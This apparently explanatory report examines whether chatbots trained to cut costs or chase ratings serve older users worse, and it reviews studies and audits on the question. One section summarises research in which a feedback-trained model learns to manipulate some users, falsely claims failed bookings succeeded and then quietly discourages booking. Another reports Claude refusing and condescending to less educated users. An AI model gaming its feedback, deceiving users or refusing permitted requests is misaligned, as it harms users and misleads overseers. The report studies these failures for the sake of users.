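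The ratings came from real people and were part of PRISM, a collection of choices between chatbot answers that records raters' demographic details. One of the tests used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, where a biased model tends to give a stereotyped answer. The simplest version of the rule reduced one model's bias score on these questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy on them fell slightly, from 63.9% to 63.2%. That is a useful improvement in how a model talks about groups of people, but the tests didn't measure whether the model became more helpful to people in those groups. Choi and colleagues also don't report results by the age of the raters.

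Another version of the rule compares groups only among people who share an "unrestricted" trait, one that answers may properly depend on. The paper gives age as an example, because a teaching chatbot should explain things differently to a child and an adult. Suppose the reward model's average probability for the preferred answer was 80% for both men and women aged 34, and 60% for both men and women aged 74. The model would pass with gender as the protected trait and age as the unrestricted one. A company that wanted to protect older users would have to list age as a protected trait, and could then find it harder to give them the patient answers they prefer.

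### Training on users' own feedback

In the experiments with averages and weights, one chatbot had to suit everyone. Training can also produce a chatbot that treats people differently if something in the conversation reveals what kind of user is writing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. Most of these users rewarded good advice, but a few rewarded harmful answers, such as ones that encouraged a bad habit. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to give them harmful answers while behaving normally with everyone else. It could tell them apart because its input included a note about each user's history and character.

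In further tests, half of the users rewarded harmful answers, and the clues to which users did so were less obvious. Similar behaviour could arise when the clue was an arbitrary trait or a subtle difference in the first message, or even when nothing distinguished the users until their second message. The model was sometimes slightly less able to tell them apart.

This can happen because a chatbot that recognises different users can score higher than one that treats everybody alike. Suppose 95% of the broadband company's customers rate a full answer at 0.9 and a polite brush-off at 0.2. The other 5% find full answers tiring and rate them at 0.8, but are so courteous that they rate a brush-off at 0.9. If everyone gets full answers, the average rating is 0.895. If the courteous customers get brush-offs, it rises to 0.900. Hardly anyone at the company would notice such a small gain, but training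 could still push the chatbot towards giving those customers brush-offs.

Older users who wrote in a recognisable way could therefore get more brush-offs if they rated them generously, or fewer if they rated them harshly. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because the researchers designed the simulated users' feedback and didn't group the users by age. The experiment also depended on users rating answers against their own interests.

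Another of their tests was closer to customer support. The chatbot tried to make a booking, and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the error, and after training it often claimed the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, which would be harder for a company to notice.

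Standard tests might not reveal this. When 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored the same as the original on general tests of flattery and toxic language. Those tests didn't include the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. A company checking whether its chatbot treats older users worse would similarly have to test it with messages like the ones older users write.

### Can a chatbot tell how old a user is?

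Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether Llama 2 Chat, an early open model, internally represents a user's age. As a language model processes a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the user's age group.

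They trained the probes on 4,000 conversations in which language models played users of different ages. On conversations not used in training, the best probe identified the user's age group (children, adolescents, adults or "older adults" over 64) with 98% accuracy. This doesn't prove that Llama could recognise real older people so well. It may have been picking up the way language models imitate them.

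The researchers also tried their system on 19 real people. After six turns, its guesses about them were right 78% of the time, averaged across age, gender and education. Only two of the 19 were over 35, so the study provides almost no evidence about real older users.

To test whether the age information affected Llama's answers, Chen and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model to make the user look like an older adult or an adolescent. They asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on age, and another language model matched each answer to the right user every time. An older adult and an adolescent are easier to tell apart than a 74-year-old and a 34-year-old. The researchers also didn't measure whether either user got worse answers.

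Some changes to the other traits clearly made answers worse. When the researchers made a user look poor, Llama wrote that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Another changed the user's education or status and said that answers became "much shorter", though nobody had told the model to write less for poorer users.

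*DAIQ* (2025) found that more recent models also infer a user's demographic traits from a question alone, at similar rates across six subject areas. The paper warns that other software could store these guesses in a profile that the user can't see or correct.

The guesses can be confidently wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three short texts to three real people whose ages and genders were on record. Most of the models confidently chose the wrong author for a text by a young person who wrote formally. The test was small and the case deliberately difficult, but it suggests that a chatbot might mistake a 34-year-old who opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" for an older user, and might not recognise a 74-year-old who writes casually as one.

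Adapting to age can also be deliberate and helpful. *TELEVAL* (2025), a test for Chinese voice assistants, gives up to five points for an answer that suits the speaker's age group, such as a calm and clear one for an elderly person, and one point for an answer with no adjustment. By this standard, a chatbot that treated the 74-year-old woman exactly like the 34-year-old man would serve her poorly.

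### Worse answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a model may give some users worse answers because of who they appear to be. The researchers put a short description of a user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country while keeping the questions the same. Any consistent drop in accuracy therefore had to come from the description.

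The models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all of which are now old. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate when the user was described as less educated or as a non-native English speaker than when the user wasn't described. The differences were smaller on 1,000 science questions. Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, Llama did so only for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small drop could have been due to chance. Among highly educated users, country made little difference to GPT-4's or Llama's accuracy, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

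Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. GPT-4 and Llama didn't refuse these users more often. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Claude sometimes declined to answer because the subject seemed outside the user's experience, even though it answered other users correctly.

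The experiment didn't vary age, so it doesn't show that older users get worse answers. It also used rather artificial descriptions, most of them written by a language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may be caricatures, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way before asking a question. Their later version, published in a journal of conference proceedings, describes the same kind of experiment on three models, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

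### Stereotypes or optimisation?

Such results have at least two possible explanations. A model may have learned stereotypes from the text it was trained on, or its training on ratings may have rewarded worse answers for some people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both. They suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training may discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead. But they tested only finished models, so they couldn't separate these causes.

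*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) has the same difficulty with age. It found that when GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a Mistral model wrote messages for different audiences, the formality of all three models' messages varied with the audience's age group. The differences were far too large to be chance. They probably reflect ideas about age that the models had learned earlier, since the test itself didn't reward short or cheap messages. However, the models had also been trained on human ratings, and a formal message isn't necessarily worse.

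The broadband company could learn more by testing its chatbot with four simulated customers who have the same kind of problem but differ in age and in how many questions they ask.

| Customer | If the chatbot has a stereotype about age | If extra questions count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 34, one question | Good service | Good service |
| 74, one question | Worse service | Good service |
| 34, six questions | Good service | Worse service |
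| 74, six questions | Worse service | Worse service |

The 74-year-old with one question and the 34-year-old with six are the most informative cases. If only the 74-year-old gets worse service, the number of questions isn't the problem. If only the 34-year-old does, the chatbot probably has no stereotype about age, and the number of questions explains any gap between the age groups.

The company would also have to compare the chatbot before and after training to find out whether its objective caused the problem. Williams and colleagues made this comparison, and the original model almost always behaved well, so we can be fairly confident that training on feedback produced the harmful behaviour. The company might instead find that a 34-year-old with six questions got worse service even before it trained the chatbot to save money.

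### Long conversations

Language models often do worse when a user gives them information a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on six kinds of task. Each model got the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns from a simulated user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, though a figure in the same paper gives the drop as 35%.

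Most of the loss was in reliability. The models could still answer well, but did so much less consistently. They tended to guess at missing details and offer a complete solution too early. Once they went wrong, they usually didn't recover, even when the user supplied the rest of the information.

This could hurt older users even with no limit on answers and no penalty for length. Suppose the broadband chatbot solves 90% of short askers' problems, and its success rate is 39% lower for long askers, which makes it 55%. If 10% of younger customers and 60% of older ones are long askers, as in the earlier model, it would solve 86% of younger customers' problems and 69% of older customers', a gap of about 17 percentage points.

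The experiment shows that spreading out the instructions does harm, but not that every extra question does. A customer who mentions her new contract only in her fifth message is in much the same position as the simulated users. The 74-year-old woman who asked four clear questions about her bill is in a different position, because the chatbot could have answered each question when she asked it.

More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require several facts, with and without a system that looks up documents, as many support chatbots do. Looking up documents improved the answers, but with every lookup method they were still worse when the question arrived in pieces. The method that did best on complete questions had the largest drop. The models with the highest scores weren't always the most robust,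 and a strong model could lose its whole advantage over a weaker one. A company that chose its chatbot by testing single questions could therefore pick one that was worse for users who spread a question over several messages.

Part of the damage comes from the chatbot's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the experiment with mathematics problems but removed the model's previous replies from the conversation. Performance partly recovered, because the models' earlier answers had often confused or distracted them.

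Removing those replies would be an easy improvement when a customer is still describing her problem, but a bad idea when she is trying to understand what the chatbot has already told her. If she asks whether "renew" means signing a new contract, the chatbot needs the reply in which it used that word.

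## Studies of older users: whether they ask more and get worse answers

The broadband example depends on older customers asking more questions than younger ones. Few studies have compared the two groups directly, and their results conflict, partly because they measure different things. Older customers might take more turns, write more words, take longer or ask more questions, and a group can score higher on one of these measures but lower on another.

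### Who uses chatbots

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Older people were much less likely than younger people to use chatbots such as ChatGPT, though older people's use had roughly doubled in two years.

| Age | Ever used a chatbot, 2024 | Ever use one, 2026 | Use one daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
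| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

(The wording of the question changed between the two surveys, so the increases are approximate.)

Only 6% of people aged 65 and over described themselves as extremely or very confident with chatbots, but most people in that age group don't use them. Among those who do, about a quarter (6 out of 23) described themselves this way, compared with nearly half of users under 30 (31 out of 65).

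*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026) found that 14% of 286 older people in Britain used generative AI such as ChatGPT, while 98% used web search. Their average age was 73, and about a third had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Because the survey was online, it missed older people who don't use the internet.

These figures cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who have never used one may still encounter a support chatbot when looking for their broadband company's phone number. But the figures suggest caution about any study of older chatbot users, because those users are still a minority of their age group and, if their number keeps growing this fast, many of next year's users will be beginners.

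### Turns, words and questions

Some of the best evidence that older people have longer conversations comes from speech systems that predate today's language models. Bost and Moore, in *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that older users had significantly longer dialogues than younger ones and were less satisfied. They identified polite language as one of the main causes of the extra length. Answering "Yes, that would be lovely, thank you" instead of "yes" makes a dialogue longer without adding a question.

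In *Being old doesn't mean acting old* (2009), Wolters, Georgila and colleagues had 26 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 people aged 18 to 29 book appointments by voice, with a hidden person playing the part of the computer. They then used a statistical method to group the users by how they had talked instead of by age. "Factual" users adapted quickly and were efficient. "Social" users treated the system more like a person and didn't adapt. Almost all the social users were older, but more than a third of the older users were factual.

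They concluded that a system should adapt to people's behaviour rather than their age. This is also a practical argument against the age forecast.

Moore worked on both papers, and they seem to draw on the same conversations, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) also says, in a review passage, that older users take more turns and use more varied and sociable language. But that passage relies on small studies, one of them led by Georgila, who worked with Wolters.

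A more recent comparison, *Spoken Dialogue System for Medical Prescription Acquisition on Smartphone* (2023), reports the number of turns. In the study, 55 French speakers dictated prescriptions to a phone app, which asked for any missing details. The last two columns below divide the averages by the success rate to give the averages per successful prescription.

| Age | Turns per session | Seconds per session | Success rate | Turns per success | Seconds per success |
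|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–28 | 3.21 | 37 | 74% | 4.3 | 50 |
| 29–40 | 3.39 | 43 | 79% | 4.3 | 54 |
| 41–59 | 3.60 | 66 | 81% | 4.4 | 81 |
| 60 and over | 3.82 | 64 | 87% | 4.4 | 74 |

The oldest group took 19% more turns than the youngest but succeeded more often, because younger users got frustrated and gave up sooner. Each success therefore took almost the same number of turns at every age. A company that paid for each answer would have no reason to prefer younger users in this case, but one that paid by the second would, because each success took the oldest group about 50% longer.

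This is weak evidence about age. Only five or six participants, about one in ten, were over 60. The effect of age is also hard to separate from that of occupation, because 57% of the youngest group were medical experts. The experts had to put some prescriptions into words from a diagram, while people without medical training only had to read them aloud.

The most useful comparison with a modern language model suggests the opposite. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete retail support tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the support agent. The tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service chatbots. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and each completed four tasks. Each combination of dialect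 and age band had about 40 people, except that the researchers could find only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

| Participants | Turns per conversation | Words per user turn | User turns with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 15.8 | 11.4 | 14.5% |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 14.3 | 14.8 | 10.3% |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 12.8% |
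| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 15.3 | 13.9 | 9.1% |

(The paper seems to count each side's messages as separate turns.)

In both dialects, the older participants wrote longer messages but asked fewer questions. Multiplying the averages suggests that they typed around 15% more words than the youngest participants but sent about a third fewer messages containing a question. Their longer messages would have added little to the cost, because GPT-4o wrote most of the text. Among speakers of Standard American English, conversations with the older group contained about 10% less text in total.

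Seshadri and colleagues don't report whether these differences are larger than chance would produce. Their participants also had little reason to ask their own questions, because the instructions set out what the customer wanted and nobody had a real bill to worry about. Most came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so the older ones were probably more at ease online than many people their age.

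### How much a small difference matters

In the model with 2,000 answers, the average older customer needed 83% more answers than the average younger one (4.4 against 2.4). The largest difference in turns among these figures is the 19% in the prescription study. If older customers needed 19% more answers, about 21% of them would be long askers instead of 60%. With the same budget and the same younger customers, the policies would give these results:

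| Policy | Younger customers helped | Older customers helped, original example | Older customers helped, if they need 19% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer limit | 90% | 40% | 79% |
| Cheapest first | 93% | 60% | 86% |
| Age forecast | 100% | 9% | 14% |

The smaller difference removes most of the gap under the two-answer limit and the cheapest-first policy. It barely helps under the age forecast, which depends only on which group costs less to serve on average, not on how much less. A company that ranked customers by age could neglect older ones because of a difference too small to notice in conversation. If older customers cost slightly less, as some did in the GPT-4o test, the same policy would put younger customers last.

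### Questions that the system causes

People also ask again when the answers are bad. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon smart speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks and recorded their conversations. The assistant often misunderstood what people wanted, and their attempts to correct it typically left the original misunderstanding unresolved and led to more errors.

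The study had no younger group, but Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier work in which older people had higher error rates with voice assistants and took longer over tasks. According to the 2019 review, one possible reason is that older speakers more often correct themselves mid-sentence, which some systems handle badly.

If errors cause many of the extra turns, the number of turns partly measures how badly the system serves someone. The broadband company might then classify a customer as expensive because its chatbot misunderstood her, and so give her less help. It could also reduce turns by improving the chatbot. Mahmood and colleagues added ChatGPT to the speakers halfway through their study, and their preliminary findings suggest that this helped the speakers handle the way people naturally talk.

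Whether a researcher is present may also affect what people ask. In *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues, 2026), 27 people aged 60 to 87 contributed 57 questions about their phones and tablets, sending some to the researchers and others to people who usually helped them. Only four were requests for confirmation that something was right. Such requests were the most common kind of question in an earlier study where a researcher was present. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that having someone there prompted people to seek reassurance.

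A chatbot that replies at once might have a similar effect, but this study didn't test that, because people rather than a chatbot answered the questions. Many participants also turned to family or other trusted helpers first. A company could therefore receive few questions from its older customers because their children had answered the rest.

The number of turns in a conversation can also reflect the system's design. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, recorded 473 sessions between 80 older adults and a voice assistant based on GPT-4o. The sessions averaged 19.4 turns and six minutes. Each followed a plan with set goals, such as talking about the participant's past, so younger adults might have taken as many turns. The study had no younger group for comparison.

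Older people might even ask fewer questions if they are quicker to accept what a chatbot tells them. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two moral dilemmas, then showed them arguments from ChatGPT against their own judgments. In one dilemma, the older group changed their ratings significantly more. A customer who accepted a wrong answer about a bill as easily would have a short chat, which the company might record as a success. But the experiment didn't measure how many questions people asked, and all the younger participants were students.

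A good test of the assumption would compare how many questions older and younger customers ask the same current chatbot about their own problems. None of these studies makes this comparison, and none covers telephone help lines or medical visits. A company that knows its customers' ages could do so from its own records, as long as it separated new questions from repeats of unanswered ones.

### Whether older users get worse results

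Older users could be worse off even if they don't ask more. In the GPT-4o test, a task counted as a success if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the information the task required. The success rates were:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
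| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

The effect of age on success depended on dialect. The oldest group did about three points better than the youngest among speakers of Standard American English, but nearly eight points worse among speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the dialects was therefore more than twice as large in the oldest group as in the youngest.

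The gap between the dialects is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues estimated that speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success overall, and about 3.5 times the odds within the group aged 55 and over.

The decline with age among speakers of African American Vernacular English is much less certain. The 22 people in the oldest group had 88 conversations in total. Even if we treat those conversations as independent, the margin of error is about 10 points on the 33.4% and about 12 points on the difference between the oldest and youngest groups. The 7.6-point decline could easily be due to chance differences in who took part.

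A company that compared its customers only by age could overlook all of this. If half its customers spoke each dialect, its success rates for the three age bands would be about 45%, 46% and 43%. These rates are similar, but the 43% is an average of 52% for older customers who speak one dialect and 33% for those who speak the other.

In the test, GPT-4o took the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong item, in 45.8% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, compared with 23.2% with speakers of Standard American English of the same age. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real users and attributed 62% of the failures to the user and about a quarter to the agent. But it is hard to divide the blame when a customer words a request in an unfamiliar way and the chatbot misreads it. Because the two groups differed in race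 as well as dialect, the test can't show whether wording alone caused the gap.

GPT-4o had no budget limit in this experiment and was not rewarded for ending chats early. The results therefore provide a baseline, but they can't show how older users would fare with a chatbot optimised to save money.

### How simulated customers can hide the problem

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users because real people are slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues checked how closely the two matched by measuring

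error = Σ wᵢ × |success with real users − success with simulated users|,

where the success rates are for tasks at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of real users' tasks at that level. Overall, simulated users succeeded in 50% of the tasks and US participants in 45.2%, a difference of only five points. But the error was 15.1 points, because the differences at separate levels partly cancelled out. Real people succeeded in 30.8% of the hardest tasks, where simulated users had always failed, and in only 39% of tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

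Some of this error may come from the method. The researchers sorted the tasks by how simulated users had done in only five attempts, so a few tasks probably looked harder or easier than they were. Even a second round of simulated users might not have matched the first. But the method can't easily explain why the error was 14.5 points for speakers of Standard American English aged 55 and over, and 20.5 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English of the same age.

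Making simulated users more realistic can help one age group and hurt another. The simulated users were polite in 39% of their turns and real people in about 20%, so the researchers told the simulated users to be less polite. Among speakers of Standard American English, the error then fell by 5.0 points for the youngest group and rose by 5.5 for the oldest. The older participants had been more polite than the younger ones, which may partly explain this.

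In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 451 real people and 31 language models simulating users. Both groups used the same chatbot, based on GPT-5.2, for the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The chatbot succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A company that tested using simulated users and required a 75% success rate before launch could therefore approve a chatbot that would fail more than a third of its real customers.

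The simulated users were easier for the chatbot to help than real people because they gave complete information early and stayed cooperative when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of real people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode, had to try again after an error, and didn't know which order to pick. This took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished in three because it explained everything in full sentences.

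Zhou and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 80 but don't report results by age, so we can't tell whether the difference was larger for older people. They also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their part poorly. In a trial, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher considered acceptable. If the filter classed confused participants as careless, it could have removed some of the people who found the chatbot hardest to use.

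Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check for success, and judged a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of check, so their success rates may not reflect whether older participants felt helped.

Telling a simulated user to behave like an older person may not solve the problem, because instructions of this kind have had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told one to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, it became more realistic in some ways but exaggerated other behaviours, and it resembled real people less overall. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users names and home cities from particular countries. The match with real participants improved for India, worsened for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

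The broadband company could still compare simulated customers aged 34 and 74, but the test would rely on the company's own idea of how a 74-year-old writes. To find out how the chatbot treats real older customers, the company would have to include some of them in the test.

### What older users want from a chatbot

Older users often need more time. Viranda and colleagues set their voice assistant to wait for three seconds of silence before replying, to allow for slower speech and longer pauses. Over 19 turns, these waits could take up nearly a minute of a six-minute session. A company that paid for a voice service by the second could save money by shortening the wait, but its chatbot would then interrupt people who pause to think or find a bill. This would make the service worse for slow speakers even if they asked no more questions than anyone else.

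Older users may also care about how a chatbot explains itself. Mathur, Rahman and Desai's *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) showed 140 older adults an illustrated story in which a voice assistant gave an older man reminders and emergency alerts and explained why. Participants rated the explanations more highly when the assistant was warm and agreeable. In emergencies, they particularly valued explanations based on what was happening in the home then, rather than on what the man had said in the past.

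A chatbot that cuts its replies to one sentence would have little room for warmth or reasons. But Mathur and colleagues had no younger group, and younger people may well prefer friendly explanations too. The participants also judged an assistant they watched somebody else use, rather than one they needed help from themselves.

Describing the problem can be difficult. Participants in the British survey mentioned trouble phrasing searches, and those who didn't use generative AI often mistrusted it or knew too little about it. More than half of these non-users were willing to try it in future, and the researchers suggest that training would help. Of the 57 questions Sharifi and colleagues collected, 24 were missing information, which was the most common flaw. Others were too vague, too wordy or full of irrelevant details.

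Sharifi and colleagues therefore had a language model clarify and rephrase each question before answering it. The share of correct solutions rose from 35% to 69%. Younger adults acting as helpers also understood the rephrased questions better (93.7% against 65.8%). The study didn't include questions from younger people, so rephrasing might help them just as much. Some of the questions may have been unusually hard, since many participants contacted the researchers only after their families had failed to solve the problem.

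A rephrasing step could reduce the number of attempts a customer needs. If she keeps trying until she gets a correct solution, and every attempt has the same chance of success, she needs an average of 2.9 attempts (1/0.35) at a 35% success rate and 1.4 at 69%. The extra computing might put off a company with a tight budget, but even if rephrasing doubled the cost of each attempt, the company would spend about the same on her as before, and she would write half as many messages.

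## Audits of deployed services: search, advertising and health care

An audit examines how a live service treats its real users, whereas in most laboratory studies of older users, people carry out tasks set by a researcher. A company can audit its own records, but outsiders usually have to use the service themselves, for instance by buying adverts and seeing who receives them. Search engines, advertising platforms and health-care software do different jobs from a support chatbot, but they can also serve a group badly because of the metric they optimise.

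### Older users of a search engine

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) checked whether Bing, Microsoft's search engine, served some age groups worse than others. The study used two weeks of records from February 2016, in which 4 million people in the United States viewed 32 million pages of results. Users had given their ages when they registered. Fewer than 1% were under 18, 13% were 18 to 34, 41% were 35 to 54, and 45% were 55 to 74.

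Few people tell a search engine whether it helped them, so the researchers relied on four measures of behaviour:

- how often people reworded a search and tried again, which suggests they were dissatisfied
- how many results they clicked on
- how many of those clicks were "successful", meaning that the person stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds
- a score that combined the outcome of the search with the effort it took

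Older users did better on all four, so at first sight Bing was neglecting the young.

One reason to doubt this is that the age groups searched for different things. Older users more often looked for a particular website (30% against 13%), which is an easy search. Younger users more often made rare searches (39% against 30%), which are harder.

The same behaviour can also mean different things at different ages. Suppose a fast reader realises after 20 seconds that a page is useless, but a slow reader needs 35. The 30-second rule counts the slow reader's visit as a success. If older people read more slowly, they will look satisfied with bad results. Mehrotra and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. Some laboratory experiments found no substantial difference in reading speed, but another found one when the text mixed relevant and irrelevant material.

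The first of their three corrections for these problems was to compare people in nearly identical situations. They kept only searches for particular websites that every age group had made at least ten times, and only cases where people saw the same results and ended up on the same page. This left 1.2 million of the 32 million views, and most of the difference between the age groups disappeared.

The second method covered all kinds of searches. In outline, it assumed that

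expected value of a measure = a + b × difficulty of the search,

with a separate a and b for each combination of age group, gender and topic. Older users still did slightly better, especially on difficult searches. But this method couldn't account for what people were trying to find.

In the third method, the researchers compared pairs of people who had made the same search and tried to judge which was more satisfied. If only one had reworded the search, they counted that person as less satisfied. Otherwise, they made a judgment only when the other measures differed by much more than age or gender was likely to explain. The estimated chance that the older person was more satisfied was never above 56%, where 50% would mean no difference.

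Older users therefore seemed slightly more satisfied than younger ones. Mehrotra and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011 data from a competing search engine. Because two companies had built these systems independently, the researchers suspected that the pattern reflected some unmeasured difference between the age groups rather than a real difference in satisfaction.

The audit is only partly reassuring about Bing. The first method kept only searches that had apparently succeeded, so it couldn't detect a group whose searches failed more often. The researchers also left out everyone over 74 and anyone whose search history suggested a different age from the one they had given. The second exclusion may have removed older people who searched in unusual ways. People who had given up on Bing were missing too. People aged 55 to 74 were the largest group, so a system that maximised average satisfaction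 would have been unlikely to neglect them.

### What a chatbot audit would have to correct for

The broadband company would need to make similar corrections, starting with one for the kinds of problems customers bring. Suppose its chatbot solves 90% of password problems and 60% of billing problems, whatever the customer's age. If 80% of younger customers' problems and 40% of older customers' problems are about passwords, and the rest are about billing, the chatbot will solve 84% of the younger group's problems and 72% of the older group's, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the mix of problems.

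The company would also have to work out what customers' behaviour means. Bing's auditors treated a repeated search as a sign of failure, but a customer who asks another question may only be checking that she has understood. The same rule would miss a customer who gives up without asking anything else. The company could get better evidence by contacting a random sample of customers a few days later, including those who abandoned their chats, and asking whether the problem was solved. It would have to phone or write to people who had stopped using the chat.

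An audit can correct for too much. Bing's auditors compared people who had seen the same results. If the broadband company compared only customers who had received the same replies, it would miss the difference in replies that it was looking for.

Correcting for the number of questions has a similar effect. Under the cheapest-first policy, customers who ask many questions have the same chance of help at any age, so an audit that compared only those customers would find no age gap. A company that published only that comparison could truthfully say that it treated equal needs equally, even though it left 40% of its older customers and 7% of its younger ones without help.

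### A job advert that reached fewer women

Advertising is a close parallel to the chatbot because a group can lose out when its members cost more to reach. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) studied a Facebook advert for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advert ran in 191 countries and was set to target both men and women aged 18 and over.

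Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The careers website offered up to 20 cents per click in every country. It later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the advert was reaching too few people.

| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Extra showings to men | Men who clicked, per 1,000 showings | Women who clicked, per 1,000 showings |
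|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747,000 | 650,000 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 663,000 | 496,000 | 34% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,000 | 284,000 | 45% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 308,000 | 225,000 | 37% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 210,000 | 176,000 | 19% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 65 and over | 192,000 | 153,000 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

(The last two columns count clicks, and a few people clicked more than once.)

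Facebook showed the advert 28% more often to men than to women. Women who saw it tended to see it more times each than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was probably larger.

Lambrecht and Tucker tested three explanations for the gap and found support for none of them. Women clicked more often than men, which counts against the idea that Facebook had learned they weren't interested. The available figures suggested that women also used Facebook more than men, so low use was an unlikely cause. The researchers also found no relationship between the gap and women's education, employment or legal equality, as there should have been if the system had picked up local prejudice about women's careers.

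They then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching different groups. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. They estimated the difference at about 13 cents for ages 25 to 34, though imprecisely, and 10 cents for ages 35 to 44. Other advertisers may have been willing to pay more to reach women because women buy more. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to buy something.

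A simple example shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose it costs 10 cents to show an advert to a man and 15 cents to show it to a woman, and the budget is $30. The system can reach 120 men and 120 women, for a total of 240 people, or it can reach 300 people by showing the advert only to men. In practice the price varies from person to person, so the system still shows the advert to women when the price is low.

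The average click cost 12 cents for both sexes, so the advertiser would not have seen the problem from its bills. The averages probably matched because the advertiser had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it lost the more expensive auctions and paid nothing for them. Similarly, the broadband company could find that its older customers cost no more than average if it looked only at the chats it had allowed to continue.

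Small campaigns in the United States on three other services had similar results. Google's advertising network showed the advert 38,000 times to men and about 26,800 times to women. The figures were about 66,200 and 52,400 on Twitter, and about 9,600 and 1,600 on Instagram. A click from a woman on Instagram cost $1.74, against $0.95 for a man, but Instagram was the one service where women were less likely than men to click, so price may not have been the only cause.

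The advertiser wanted clicks at a low price and didn't use gender to choose its audience, but women still missed information about careers. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see inside Facebook's system, so they couldn't tell whether the system used gender. They also didn't vary the price themselves, and they describe their evidence for the price explanation as suggestive. All the results come from one advert, and they don't show whether anyone missed a job because of how it was shown.

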